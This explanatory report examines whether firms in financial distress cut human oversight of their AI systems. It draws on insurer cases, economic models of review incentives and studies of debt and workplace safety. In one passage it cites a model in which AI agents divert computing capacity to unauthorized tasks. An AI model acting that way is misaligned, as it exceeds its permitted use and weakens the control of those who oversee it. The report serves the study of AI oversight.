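# Financial distress at firms that deploy AI and the loss of human oversight

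## Human oversight, its cost, and what financial distress means

Companies that use artificial intelligence in their own operations usually pay people to oversee it. These people test a system before it goes live, read some or all of its output, approve its riskier actions and switch it off when it goes wrong. Their wages are a cost, and a company short of money looks for costs to cut. Nobody appears to have directly measured whether firms in financial trouble cut AI oversight more than healthy firms do, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from economic theory, studies of other kinds of safety spending, and cases in which oversight failed or was reduced.

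In this report, a *deploying firm* is a company that uses an AI system in its own work, as distinct from the company that built the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. This report also includes testing before launch, so it uses *human oversight* to mean the work people do to test, review, approve, monitor, correct or stop an automated system.

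### One deployment and its costs

American health insurers often decide before a treatment whether they will pay for it, a process called prior authorization. It is routine in Medicare Advantage, the program in which private insurers cover older Americans at government expense. In 2021 the largest of these insurers, UnitedHealthcare, was adding new software to the process. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on the company's internal minutes to describe people's role in the process in unusual detail.

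The insurer began with testing. In March 2021 an internal committee saw a presentation on a model that sorted requests into those it could "auto approve" and those it would "force pend", meaning hold for a review team. Such a hold is a *checkpoint*, a point at which an automated process must wait for a person's approval. To decide whether to hold a request for review, the model considered how often the insurer already denied the service, the risk of fraud or waste, and the money the company would save by approving the request automatically instead of paying people to review it.

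Requests that reached a person went to a nurse or doctor, who had a second tool that pointed to relevant evidence in the file. The clinician still had to verify that evidence. In the company's tests, the tool cut six to ten minutes from each review, which would save 100,000 to 167,000 hours of staff time over a million requests.

UnitedHealthcare's stated rule was that only a human reviewer could issue a final denial. The minutes don't give the cost of that step. But former executives of Cigna, a rival insurer, told ProPublica in 2023 that each denial cost a few hundred dollars when it went through the normal sequence of data entry, a nurse's screening and a medical director's review, so paying a small claim was cheaper than denying it.

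The same committee monitored the system and had the power to stop it. In May 2021 it tentatively approved the sorting model and agreed to revisit whether some rules should change from automatic decision to forced hold. At that meeting members also worried about the expense of "increasing manual review rates". Testing may cost far more for newer systems. An *AI agent*, a system that carries out several steps and takes actions with little human direction, can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that most firms deploying an agent cannot afford to test it thoroughly.

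Overruling the software also costs money, and insurance is an unusual example of this. In 2022 the average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with about $1,907 for thirty days of home health visits. A reviewer who sides with the patient may commit the insurer to the larger sum. In its internal analyses, another insurer, CVS, separated savings on "administrative costs", meaning reviewers' salaries and time, from savings on "medical costs", meaning care it did not have to pay for. An insurer therefore has two reasons to reduce review, so a case from this industry cannot by itself show that managers were trying to save on reviewers' wages.

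### Four ways oversight shrinks

The most obvious way to cut oversight is to remove a checkpoint, for instance by letting software decide a class of requests that it previously had to hold for a person. This changes a written rule, so an auditor can find it. How much it matters depends on what the checkpoint guarded. If software may approve insurance claims on its own but not deny them, removing the checkpoint costs the insurer money but does not harm the patient. If an AI agent no longer has to ask before it deletes files or sends payments, it may do damage before anyone reviews its actions.

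A firm can also keep its after-the-fact audits but sample fewer cases. Suppose a software fault makes one in 200 denials wrong. An auditor who pulls 500 denials at random has about a 92 percent chance of drawing at least one wrong one. With 100 denials, the chance falls to about 39 percent, and the audit reports may even look better because they list fewer errors.

Heavier caseloads are harder to see. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated naviHealth, which has the same parent company as UnitedHealthcare. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates how many days of nursing-facility care the patient will need. Case managers ran the algorithm, gathered the medical records and recommended for or against more care. One case manager had 27 patients, a number that had reached 40 in a recent week, and told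 the reporters it was impossible to handle every case properly.

Cigna's figures are more extreme. According to ProPublica, its doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, it would have taken about 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time over those two months. Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The reply is fair, and it means PxDx is not evidence about AI specifically, but the same calculation applies to bulk sign-off whether AI or simpler software produces the list.

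Finally, a reviewer can keep the job, the caseload and the file but lose the authority to disagree. In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the days its algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to under 1 percent. Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal. The company said it neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. It said that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several performance measures. Both accounts can be partly true, since a physician did make the final decision. But a supervisor had told staff that one such physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

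The review that remains in such cases is usually called *nominal review*. It exists on paper, but the reviewer has too little time, information or authority to catch errors. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) write that an effective reviewer must know the system's limits, see what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. They hold deploying firms responsible for supplying the hours, training and authority. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) describe a "toothless human-in-the-loop" at insurers whose plans must by law have a professional review every denial.

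All this makes the subject hard to study from outside. A written policy can show that a checkpoint is missing, but little else. A headcount would help with estimating caseloads, but it would not show whether the doctors included were free to say no. It may also be hard to get. In July 2026 two senators, writing for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), were still asking UnitedHealthcare how many employees and contractors evaluated these requests, and how many of them were doctors.

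### Distress, earnings pressure and haste

A firm is in *financial distress* when it has trouble paying its debts, or probably soon will. People often confuse distress with *leverage*, which is how much of a firm is financed by debt, usually measured as debt divided by assets. A firm with $100 million in assets and $60 million in debt has leverage of 0.6. If its assets lose a quarter of their value, leverage rises to 0.8 without any new borrowing. High leverage makes distress more likely, but a water utility with steady customers can carry heavy debt for decades without missing a payment.

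A *financing constraint* is a separate problem in which a firm cannot raise money at reasonable cost, even for spending that would pay off. Suppose a review team costs $1 million this year and would prevent $3 million in refunds and fines two years from now. A firm with good credit can borrow the $1 million. A constrained firm has to pay for the team out of this year's cash or go without it. Some constrained firms have no debt because no bank would lend to them.

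*Earnings pressure* is pressure on managers to meet profit forecasts or support the share price, and financially healthy firms face it too. UnitedHealth Group, for example, bought NaviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion, and executives promoted the business to investors as a source of growth. Ross and Herman report that the targets tightened while "profits soared". The fullest account of reviewers losing their authority therefore concerns a firm that had no trouble paying its debts. The CVS case is closer to financial distress. In April 2021, under pressure to cut costs in its Medicare Advantage division, CVS deployed an AI tool to reduce spending on nursing facilities. Within seven months, it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. But cost pressure on one division is weak evidence of whether the whole company can meet its obligations.

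Haste can also reduce oversight. In a boom, even a firm with plenty of money may adopt systems faster than it can find people to check them. Mello and colleagues cite a large insurer with 1,000 AI tools, and they consider meaningful oversight of that many unrealistic. Such a firm might spend more on oversight every year while each tool receives less attention.

Financial distress, earnings pressure and haste can all affect a firm at once, but they should differ in when and where they appear. Cuts caused by distress should cluster around debt payments and lost credit, at private companies as much as listed ones. Cuts caused by earnings pressure should cluster near reporting dates, even at firms with plenty of cash. Haste should be worst when money is easy to raise, which is the opposite of the pattern expected from distress.

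### What else could explain thin oversight

Even if a struggling firm had fewer people checking its AI, that alone would not show that financial trouble was the reason.

Less review may be needed because the AI has improved. UnitedHealthcare's minutes contain a version of this argument. Early tests of the sorting model produced faster handling and more denials, and the minutes attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, review became more accurate as well as faster. Appeals seem to suggest otherwise, but they are a poor sample. In federal data cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which cover requests processed in June 2024, the insurer reversed 99.7 percent of the appealed denials of nursing-facility admission. Across Medicare Advantage, however, patients and providers contested only 11.5 percent of denials in 2024, according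 to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, and they presumably picked the stronger cases. Federal inspectors who examined a sample of denials from 2019, appealed or not, found that 13 percent of the requests should have been approved. Examining similar samples from before and after a change in review would test the argument much better than appeals can.

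Managers also copy one another. The former executive who led the work on PxDx told ProPublica that his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. NaviHealth sold its services to Humana and regional health plans as well as to its sister company. When a practice spreads through job moves and shared vendors, rich and poor firms may adopt it in the same year for the same reason.

Bad management is the most difficult rival explanation, because it can cause both financial distress and weak oversight. Mello and colleagues report that many insurers failed to document how accurate their models were. A firm with that lapse may also lose track of its cash, and its oversight would have been poor before the distress began.

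Causation might also run in reverse, from distress to AI practices. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) reviews research in which adopting AI lowers a firm's financial risk and eases its financing constraints, and in which firms short of resources tend to adopt AI superficially. Any of these routes could produce a simple correlation between AI practices and distress.

### The test that would settle it

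An experiment that dealt with these rivals would start with similar firms that use similar AI for similar work. Some of them would then suffer a loss of cash that had nothing to do with how well they were run. A large loan might happen to fall due in a month when banks have stopped lending, or a major customer might go bankrupt. Researchers would measure oversight at every firm before and after, and compare the changes:

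effect of the shock = (change at firms that lost cash) − (change at firms that did not)

Suppose reviewers at both groups of firms initially spend ten minutes on each case. A year later, they spend six minutes at the firms that lost cash and eight at the others. Better software and imitation can explain the two-minute drop common to both groups. The shock caused the further two-minute drop at the firms that lost cash, and bad management cannot explain it because the shock hit firms at random. Including private companies, which have no share price to defend, would help separate the effect of distress from that of earnings pressure.

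Besides minutes per case, the researchers would need the share of actions that wait at a checkpoint, the fraction of output that auditors sample, and how often a reviewer's objection stands. The best test would be to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Part of this is already practical. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the success rate of human review as measurable, and reports the reliability, oversight burden and running cost of people and AI working together.

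No known study applies such a design to AI, though a working paper in finance or accounting may have been overlooked. The closest in subject, *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, covers the adoption of AI but not the people who check it. Research on oversight does cover these people, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes it as mostly conceptual work and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, with research in real workplaces only beginning. The firms that could supply the missing data have little reason to publish it, especially while they are in financial trouble.

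## Why a firm short of money might cut review, and why it might not

Without direct measurements, a good place to start is with what a cash-poor firm would gain by cutting review. Checking one AI output is a small investment. The firm pays a reviewer today, and in return it may avoid a loss months or years later, when a customer sues or a regulator orders refunds. A firm that cares only about its own money will pay for the review if

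c < p · d · L · s / (1 + r)^t

Here c is the cost of reviewing one case, p is the share of cases in which the AI makes a serious error, d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and L is what an uncaught error eventually costs the firm. The firm bears that cost only if it is still in business, and s is the chance that it will be. The loss arrives t years later, so the firm discounts it at r, its cost of capital.

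Suppose a review costs $3, the AI makes a serious error in one case in 1,000, reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, and each error they miss costs the firm $8,000 two years later. Before discounting, a review saves $4.80 on average. A healthy firm that is sure to survive and can raise money at 8 percent values that saving at about $4.12, so it keeps the review. A distressed firm with a 60 percent chance of survival and a 25 percent cost of capital values the same saving at about $1.84, so it cuts the review.

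These numbers are invented, but they help separate two effects. If only the chance of survival falls, the review is worth $2.47, too little to justify doing it. If only the cost of capital rises, the review is worth $3.07, so a firm that is short of credit but sure to survive would still have reason to review, but only barely. The 25 percent must reflect how scarce cash is inside the firm. If it includes the lenders' charge for the risk of default, the calculation counts that risk twice.

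A small change in a firm's finances can also end review of a whole class of cases. With capital at 8 percent, the firm in the example stops reviewing once its chance of survival drops below about 73 percent. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find similar jumps in a model of individual workers, who can do a task themselves, hand it to AI and check the result, or use the result unchecked. A slight difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change which option is best. A real firm handles many kinds of cases, so its cuts would probably be more gradual, starting with the cases where review barely paid for itself.

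### Better AI can look like distress

If the AI improves until it makes a serious error in only one case in 10,000, a review is worth about 41 cents to the healthy firm and 18 cents to the distressed one, and both cut it. Someone who saw only the distressed firm might blame its debts, even though the healthy firm cut review too.

In this example, the two firms behave differently only when the error rate is between about one in 610 and one in 1,370. If errors are more common than that, both firms review, and if they are rarer, neither does. A study of firms whose AI error rates fell outside this range would find no effect of distress, even if the theory were correct.

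Managers also have to estimate the error rate, and they may be too optimistic. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited time among projects done with AI. A more capable AI improves their joint results if the worker judges it accurately, but if the worker overrates it, effort can fall so fast that the results get worse. A manager who similarly believes that errors have fallen to one in 10,000, when they are still one in 1,000, could cancel a review worth more than it costs and lose the records that would have exposed the mistake.

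The cost of checking also varies by task. *The Checking Problem*, a 2026 paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that this cost may limit deployment more than the frequency of errors does. According to the paper, checking fields extracted from documents is much cheaper than extracting them, but checking judgment-heavy work costs nearly as much as making the decision. A firm cutting review to save money would therefore save the most on judgment-heavy work.

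Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow because computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying it depends on scarce human time and experience. If firms automate junior jobs, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check the AI's work later. In their model, a firm spends more on verification as its liability grows and as it deploys more AI agents, and less as the agents become better aligned with what people want. As liability approaches zero, verification falls toward the minimum feasible level. Their equation doesn't include debts or cash shortages, but distress would have a similar effect to low liability, because a firm that may not survive to pay a claim has less reason to fear one.

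### Debt, limited liability and thin assets

The owners of a limited company can lose no more than they have put in. Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained in *Theory of the Firm* how this gives the owners of an indebted company a reason to take gambles in which they get the gains and lenders bear most of the losses. Economists call this *risk shifting*.

Suppose a company will have $10 million when $11 million of debt falls due. If nothing changes, the lenders take the $10 million and the owners get nothing. Dropping AI review would save $3 million but create a 50% chance of an $8 million loss, so on average it would leave the company $1 million worse off. The owners would still favor it. If no loss occurs, the company has $13 million, pays its debt and leaves them $2 million. If the loss occurs, they get nothing, as they would have anyway. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $10 million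 to $8 million. How often real firms gamble this way is an empirical question.

Owners may also neglect review without wanting to gamble. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, described what economists now call *debt overhang*, in which a firm's owners turn down a worthwhile investment because too much of the gain would go to lenders. The $1 million review team in the earlier example would prevent $3 million in refunds and fines. If the firm is otherwise $2.5 million short of what it owes, the first $2.5 million of that benefit goes to its lenders. The owners would put in $1 million and get back $500,000.

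Most assets keep their value only if the firm keeps spending on them, and Myers counted maintenance, labor and staff training among the expenses that a firm with risky debt might skip. Reviewing AI output seems to be another such expense. But in Myers's model, the problem arises only when the debt falls due after the firm has to decide whether to invest. If it falls due earlier and the firm cannot pay, the lenders take over and make the investment themselves.

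Lenders would have trouble using a contract to stop a firm from cutting review. They would have to show that the skipped spending would have paid off, but the estimates usually come from managers, who can make them pessimistic. This would be especially hard to show for AI review, because its main benefit is errors that never reach a customer.

Risk shifting and debt overhang are conflicts between a firm's owners and its lenders. The theory of the *judgment-proof firm*, one with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, brings in the people an AI system harms. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of a party with $30,000 in assets, which treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. When the law makes injurers pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful, those with very few assets take no care. Above that level, care increases with wealth.

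In the review example, suppose a fault in the AI causes 1,000 errors and courts award $8,000 for each, or $8 million in total. A firm with only $2 million in assets can lose at most $2,000 per error. At $2,000 per error, a review is worth about $1.03 to the firm, even if it has no debt and can raise money at 8 percent. A young company with little property may therefore be judgment-proof without being in financial distress.

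The legal standard can change this result. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, even for errors its reviewers missed. Shavell shows that this makes firms with limited assets more careful than strict liability would. Suppose the whole $8,000 loss in the original example consists of damages, and courts accept a review of every case as proper care. The review then protects the firm from liability for all errors, including the 40 percent that reviewers miss. This makes the review worth about $3.07 to the distressed firm, slightly more than its $3 cost. But if courts can't tell real review from nominal review, the firm can get the same protection for less money by reviewing cases only nominally.

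The loss per error also depends on how the law divides responsibility between the deploying firm and the developer of the AI. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents a model in which making the operator liable for harm to third parties gives it the right incentive to supervise. Making the developer liable weakens that incentive but encourages investment in accuracy. Operator liability is desirable in the model only if it leads to supervision, and a firm with no assets may not respond to it. An earlier result by Hay and Spier (2005), cited in the paper, fits this case: when a product's users cannot pay for all the harm they cause, making its manufacturer cover the shortfall may be desirable.

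### Harm that the firm never pays for

Even a financially healthy firm may cut worthwhile review, because its decision rule counts only its own losses. A patient or borrower may lose far more from an AI error than the firm ever pays them. A calculation of whether review benefits everyone has to include those losses. It also has to leave out the firm's chance of survival, because a wrongful denial harms the patient whether or not the insurer later goes bankrupt.

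The better AI makes one serious error in 10,000 cases. If each uncaught error costs outsiders $60,000 on top of the $8,000 it costs the firm, a review is worth about $3.50 to the firm and outsiders combined, discounted at 8 percent. That is more than the $3 the review costs, but the healthy firm still cuts it because its own share of the benefit is 41 cents.

Such uncounted harm doesn't prove that every firm should review more, because the benefit depends partly on what firms give up to pay for it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorized tasks, raising the risk of a loss that everyone shares. Firms can pay for verification that reduces the agents' incentive to do this. But when all firms pay for more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the improvement.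 More verification alone may not leave people better off, but a small, coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

The decision rule treats the share of errors that reviewers catch as fixed, but that share depends on how hard they look. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. A manager can't easily observe effort, so paying reviewers for correct results may seem sensible.

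Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, identified a problem they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

To see why, suppose a firm pays a bonus for each case that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who approves everything unread earns it with probability 1 − p, because the AI is usually right. One who checks properly also catches a share d of the errors, which raises the probability by p·d. If checking costs the reviewer e in time and effort, it is worth doing only if

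bonus ≥ e / (p · d)

With an effort cost of $3 and a catch rate of 60 percent, the required bonus soon becomes absurdly large. The table compares the bonus with what a review is worth to each of the two firms in the earlier example.

| Serious errors by the AI | Value of a review, healthy firm | Value of a review, distressed firm | Smallest bonus per correct case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | $41.15 | $18.43 | $500 |
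| 1 in 1,000 | $4.12 | $1.84 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.41 | $0.18 | $50,000 |

The firm would pay this bonus on almost every case, since almost every case is correct. It would do better to rely on the AI alone, delay adopting it, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, all of which the Wharton summary lists as possible responses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a related effect in investment work. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so it can raise the pay needed to prevent shirking.

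Bonuses grow this large partly because the firm cannot fine reviewers for their mistakes. A $5,000 fine for each missed error would provide the same incentive as a $5,000 bonus for each correct case, and the firm would seldom have to collect it. But few reviewers would accept such a contract, and many, like Shavell's injurers, would have too little money to pay the fine.

Spot checks alone do not solve the problem. If the firm audits one case in 100 and pays a bonus only on those, the bonus must be 100 times as large, so the average cost is the same. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay rises in proportion to correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. More complicated schemes, such as a prize for an entire batch without errors, have a lower minimum payment, which grows with the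 logarithm of 1/p if reviewers are neutral about risk. When errors fall from one in ten to one in 10,000, 1/p increases a thousandfold but its logarithm only fourfold. The paradox may therefore be much milder than the simple bonus formula suggests, although the cost still has no upper limit.

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors in a small share of cases and pay reviewers for catching them. The incentive then depends on how often the firm plants errors, which it can control, rather than on how often the AI makes them. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, the bonus needs to be $250. Reviewers catch 60 percent of the planted errors, so the firm pays an average of $3 per case in bonuses, exactly the cost of the reviewers' effort. Preparing the planted cases costs extra.

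The method depends on reviewers not knowing which errors were planted. A firm can create these errors by altering correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk, or reuse real mistakes that reviewers have caught, which look more natural. A firm that has already cut review will have fewer real mistakes to reuse. The evidence for the method is also limited, because Yin and colleagues tested it with real survey and protein data but assumed how reviewers would respond to the payments.

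A firm could instead pay an hourly wage and record how long each review takes. These records would at least expose bulk approval of the kind ProPublica reported at Cigna, though a reviewer can spend a long time on a case without paying close attention.

None of these methods makes a review more valuable to the firm. With one error in 10,000, both firms would still rather save the $3 than pay for a review, even if their reviewers are diligent. Concentrating review on risky cases can help, and the Wharton summary recommends AI whose weak spots people can predict. Suppose 90 percent of the errors occur in an identifiable tenth of the cases. Even with the better AI, each review in that tenth is worth about $3.70 to the healthy firm, which keeps it, and $1.66 to the distressed firm, which cuts it.

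### Why a struggling firm might keep its reviewers

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, argue that firms close to insolvency may spend more on precautions than is good for society, because money spent on precautions can't later be used to pay claims. The distressed firm in the example has a 40 percent chance of failing. If its owners can't withdraw its cash, each dollar left in the company is worth only 60 cents to them. A $3 review therefore costs them $1.80, slightly less than the $1.84 it is worth, so they keep it. If they can pay themselves a dividend first, the review costs them the full $3 and they cut it. Lenders often restrict dividends at troubled companies, which would favor review in this case. But a firm that may miss next week's payroll will probably spend the money on something more urgent.

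Managers may also be more cautious than owners. Myers's model assumes that managers act for shareholders, but Myers also mentions the idea that they avoid heavy debt to protect their jobs and personal wealth. An investor with shares in fifty companies can absorb the failure of one, while a chief executive may lose their only job over an AI scandal. That could be a good reason to keep reviewers, but it becomes weaker if the chief executive expects to lose the job anyway unless costs fall by the end of the quarter.

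Lenders also have reason to protect review, since an expensive AI failure could leave less money to repay them. Loan agreements often give them more influence when a borrower gets into trouble, but they may use it to demand cost cuts. A lender with a claim on the firm's best assets may also be repaid before the people harmed by the firm's AI, so it has little reason to spend money preventing that harm. Lender monitoring is therefore more likely to preserve review that protects the firm's cash than review that protects outsiders.

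Organizational psychology also predicts tighter control. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that organizations under threat tend to centralize authority, rely on familiar procedures and consider less information. A firm that reacted this way might require a senior manager to approve more of its AI system's actions, and might keep any existing human review out of habit. But the same reaction could make review less effective even if the firm added checkpoints, because managers who consider less information may ignore a junior reviewer's warning.

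Finally, a firm short of money may be unable to afford the AI system that would replace its reviewers. It may need to buy new software, change old databases and pay for both the reviewers and the system for a time. A lack of financing could delay the change and keep the existing staff in place. This effect should be strongest where automation needs a large initial investment. A firm that already has the software and can remove a checkpoint by changing a setting does not face this obstacle, and it starts saving money immediately.

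## What studies of indebted and cash-poor firms found about safety and controls

A firm short of money has reasons to cut review and reasons to keep it, and only data can show which firms usually do. The closest large body of data is on workplace safety. Like AI review, safety spending costs money now and brings its benefits later, mostly by preventing harm.

The most thorough of these studies is Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They count as safety spending both better machines and the employee time taken up by training, supervision and audits of whether staff follow procedures. Companies don't usually track what they spend on safety, so they looked at how many workers were injured.

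### Debt and injuries at American workplaces

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects injury logs from a large sample of workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw matched the logs from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the firms that owned the workplaces. This gave them 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 firms.

Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself in other years, a method called *establishment fixed effects*, and allowed for changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year. Simply comparing firms with more and less debt would be misleading. Heavy machinery injures people and also makes good collateral, so firms with dangerous factories may borrow more for reasons unrelated to safety.

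When a firm's debt rose by about 22 cents per dollar of assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. At a factory with 1,000 workers and the average of about 41 injuries a year, that is roughly two more injuries. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent. The effect is modest, but larger than earlier estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine changes injury rates.

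The results for cash were weaker. Firms with more cash in the bank had fewer injuries, as did firms with more cash coming in, but both relationships disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. Perhaps good managers produce both healthy cash flow and safe factories, and the cash itself has no effect on safety. Or the data may have been too limited to show an effect, since the workplaces that appeared more than once did so only about three times on average.

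Fixed effects remove only what stays constant at a workplace, so they would miss a decline in management that may raise both debt and injuries over several years. The cost of injuries probably wasn't driving the borrowing, because injuries rose one and two years after debt did, and future debt had no relationship with current injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against treating the debt result as strong evidence of causation. Many of these firms were also probably in no danger of missing a payment.

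### Three sudden changes in cash

Cohn and Wardlaw next looked for events that caused firms to gain or lose cash almost at random. For each event, they matched workplaces whose owners gained or lost cash with similar workplaces whose owners didn't, and compared the changes in injuries.

In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, and they brought back $312 billion. Injury rates at firms with foreign profits then fell, relative to firms without them, by about 2.4 percent of the average rate. The two groups looked similar beforehand and their injury rates had been moving together, so this is the least confounded of the tests. But multinationals may have been changing in ways that domestic firms were not. When Cohn and Wardlaw paired workplaces only within the same industry, the estimate stayed the same size but was no longer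 statistically significant in the simpler of their two models.

Cohn and Wardlaw also used the financial crisis to study workplace safety at firms that were short of cash. Lending froze in late 2007, and firms with a lot of debt due within the year had trouble refinancing it. Relative to firms with little debt coming due, their injury rates rose by about 2.8 percent of the average rate. But the two groups of paired workplaces still differed in industry and size, and their injury rates had already been diverging before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw paired the workplaces again on one trait at a time, including the earlier trend in injuries. The estimate was positive every time and statistically significant in all but one case.

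Their last test used the price of oil, which rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 and then collapsed. They looked at non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers. A higher oil price gives the parent company more cash to spend on a chemical plant, for example, without making the plant's own products more valuable. A doubling of the oil price was associated with injuries about 2.2 percent below average at these workplaces, but the sample included only 150 workplaces with 19 owners.

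To compare the events, Cohn and Wardlaw converted each result to the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a firm's cash flow. An increase of that size lowers injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent of the average. These figures are extrapolations. The tax windfall, for example, was only about 28 percent of a standard deviation. The 11.9 percent figure comes from the crisis and may be too high, since the estimate in the March 2016 version of the paper works out to about 9 percent.

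Each test has a different weakness, so a rival explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three nearly unrelated groups of firms. The tax and oil results were also stronger at firms with more debt, as expected if a shortage of money was the cause. Wardlaw's explanation, quoted by The Safety Mag, is that firms with cash problems end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims", whose value is hard to measure or takes years to appear. Review of AI output is a soft claim in this sense.

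### Indebted firms with fewer violations

By contrast, an older study by Golbe and Filer, *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, found fewer serious safety violations at firms with more debt. The difference was clearest where profit margins were low. The study covered 5,492 government safety inspections at 793 American plants between 1972 and 1987. It also found fewer serious violations at firms with higher profit margins, which fits the idea that more profitable firms can afford to spend more on safety. To explain the debt finding, Golbe and Filer suggest that lenders may watch indebted firms more closely, or that managers near bankruptcy may be extra careful to avoid it.

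The debt result depends on the method. In a simple comparison, firms with more debt had more violations. They had fewer only when Golbe and Filer controlled for lasting differences between plants.

Cohn and Wardlaw offer several explanations for the conflict, including the older study's small sample and its lack of fixed effects for workplaces or firms. The lack of fixed effects may not explain much, however. Golbe and Filer used a looser method, *random effects*, which assumes that a plant's hidden traits are unrelated to its owner's debts. Yet their own results led them to conclude that plants prone to violations tended to belong to indebted firms. Fully controlling for those traits would probably have strengthened their finding.

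Cohn and Wardlaw's better argument is that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule, so counting violations is not the same as counting injuries. Golbe and Filer themselves raise a similar possibility. American safety standards of the time specified machinery and procedures in detail, and a lender can check a machine guard more easily than the quality of training. An indebted firm might therefore spend on what outsiders can see, and get fewer violations without becoming safer. The equivalent at a firm that deploys AI would be keeping human review in name only.

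This can't be the whole explanation, because a British study also counted violations and found the opposite. *Debt-laden firms are more likely to risk work safety* (2020) reports on research by Fan of the Australian National University and colleagues, who studied more than 4,000 manufacturers in the United Kingdom. A 20 percent increase in debt was associated with a roughly equal increase in breaches of health and safety rules. Britain's rules and inspectors differ from those in America in the 1970s and 1980s, but no one seems to have worked out which difference explains the conflicting results.

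Few of the firms in the American study were in serious trouble, either. Only about 3 percent of the inspections were at plants whose parent company was losing money on its operations. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary borrowing than about distress.

### When lenders gain control

Loan contracts usually contain *covenants*, promises such as keeping short-term assets above a set multiple of short-term debts. A firm that breaks one is in default even if it has made every payment. The lender can then demand early repayment, but more often it renegotiates the loan and gains influence over how the firm spends.

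Researchers can also use covenants as cutoffs for comparing firms. If a contract requires a ratio of at least 1.20, a firm at 1.19 is in almost the same financial condition as one at 1.21, but only the firm at 1.19 has breached the covenant and given its lender new power. Comparing firms just above and below such a cutoff is called a *regression discontinuity design*.

Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, studied 2,049 American firms between 2000 and 2017. In the year after a firm breached a debt covenant, its recorded health and safety violations rose by about 22 percent. The rise was 25 percent when the sample was limited to firms within 20 percent of the covenant threshold. That range is wide, since for a required ratio of 1.20 it includes firms from 0.96 to 1.44, but the researchers also adjusted for each firm's distance from the threshold.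 They also found higher injury rates in a separate government survey of large, hazardous workplaces.

They suggest two ways a breach could lead to an accident. The lender may tighten credit, leaving less money for safety, or the firm may cut jobs to reassure the lender. They cite Falato and Liang (2016), who found that employment fell by about 10 percent in the year after a breach. The remaining workers may then have too much to do, like the case managers at naviHealth whose caseloads kept growing.

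The rise in violations was statistically significant at firms without a credit rating but not at firms with one, and at firms with weak unions but not strong ones. Chatterjee and colleagues take this as evidence that tight finances make the problem worse and unions limit it. But the estimates for rated and unrated firms are close and imprecise, and a rough calculation suggests chance could explain the difference. The same is true of the union result. The contrast between firms with high and low debt is more convincing.

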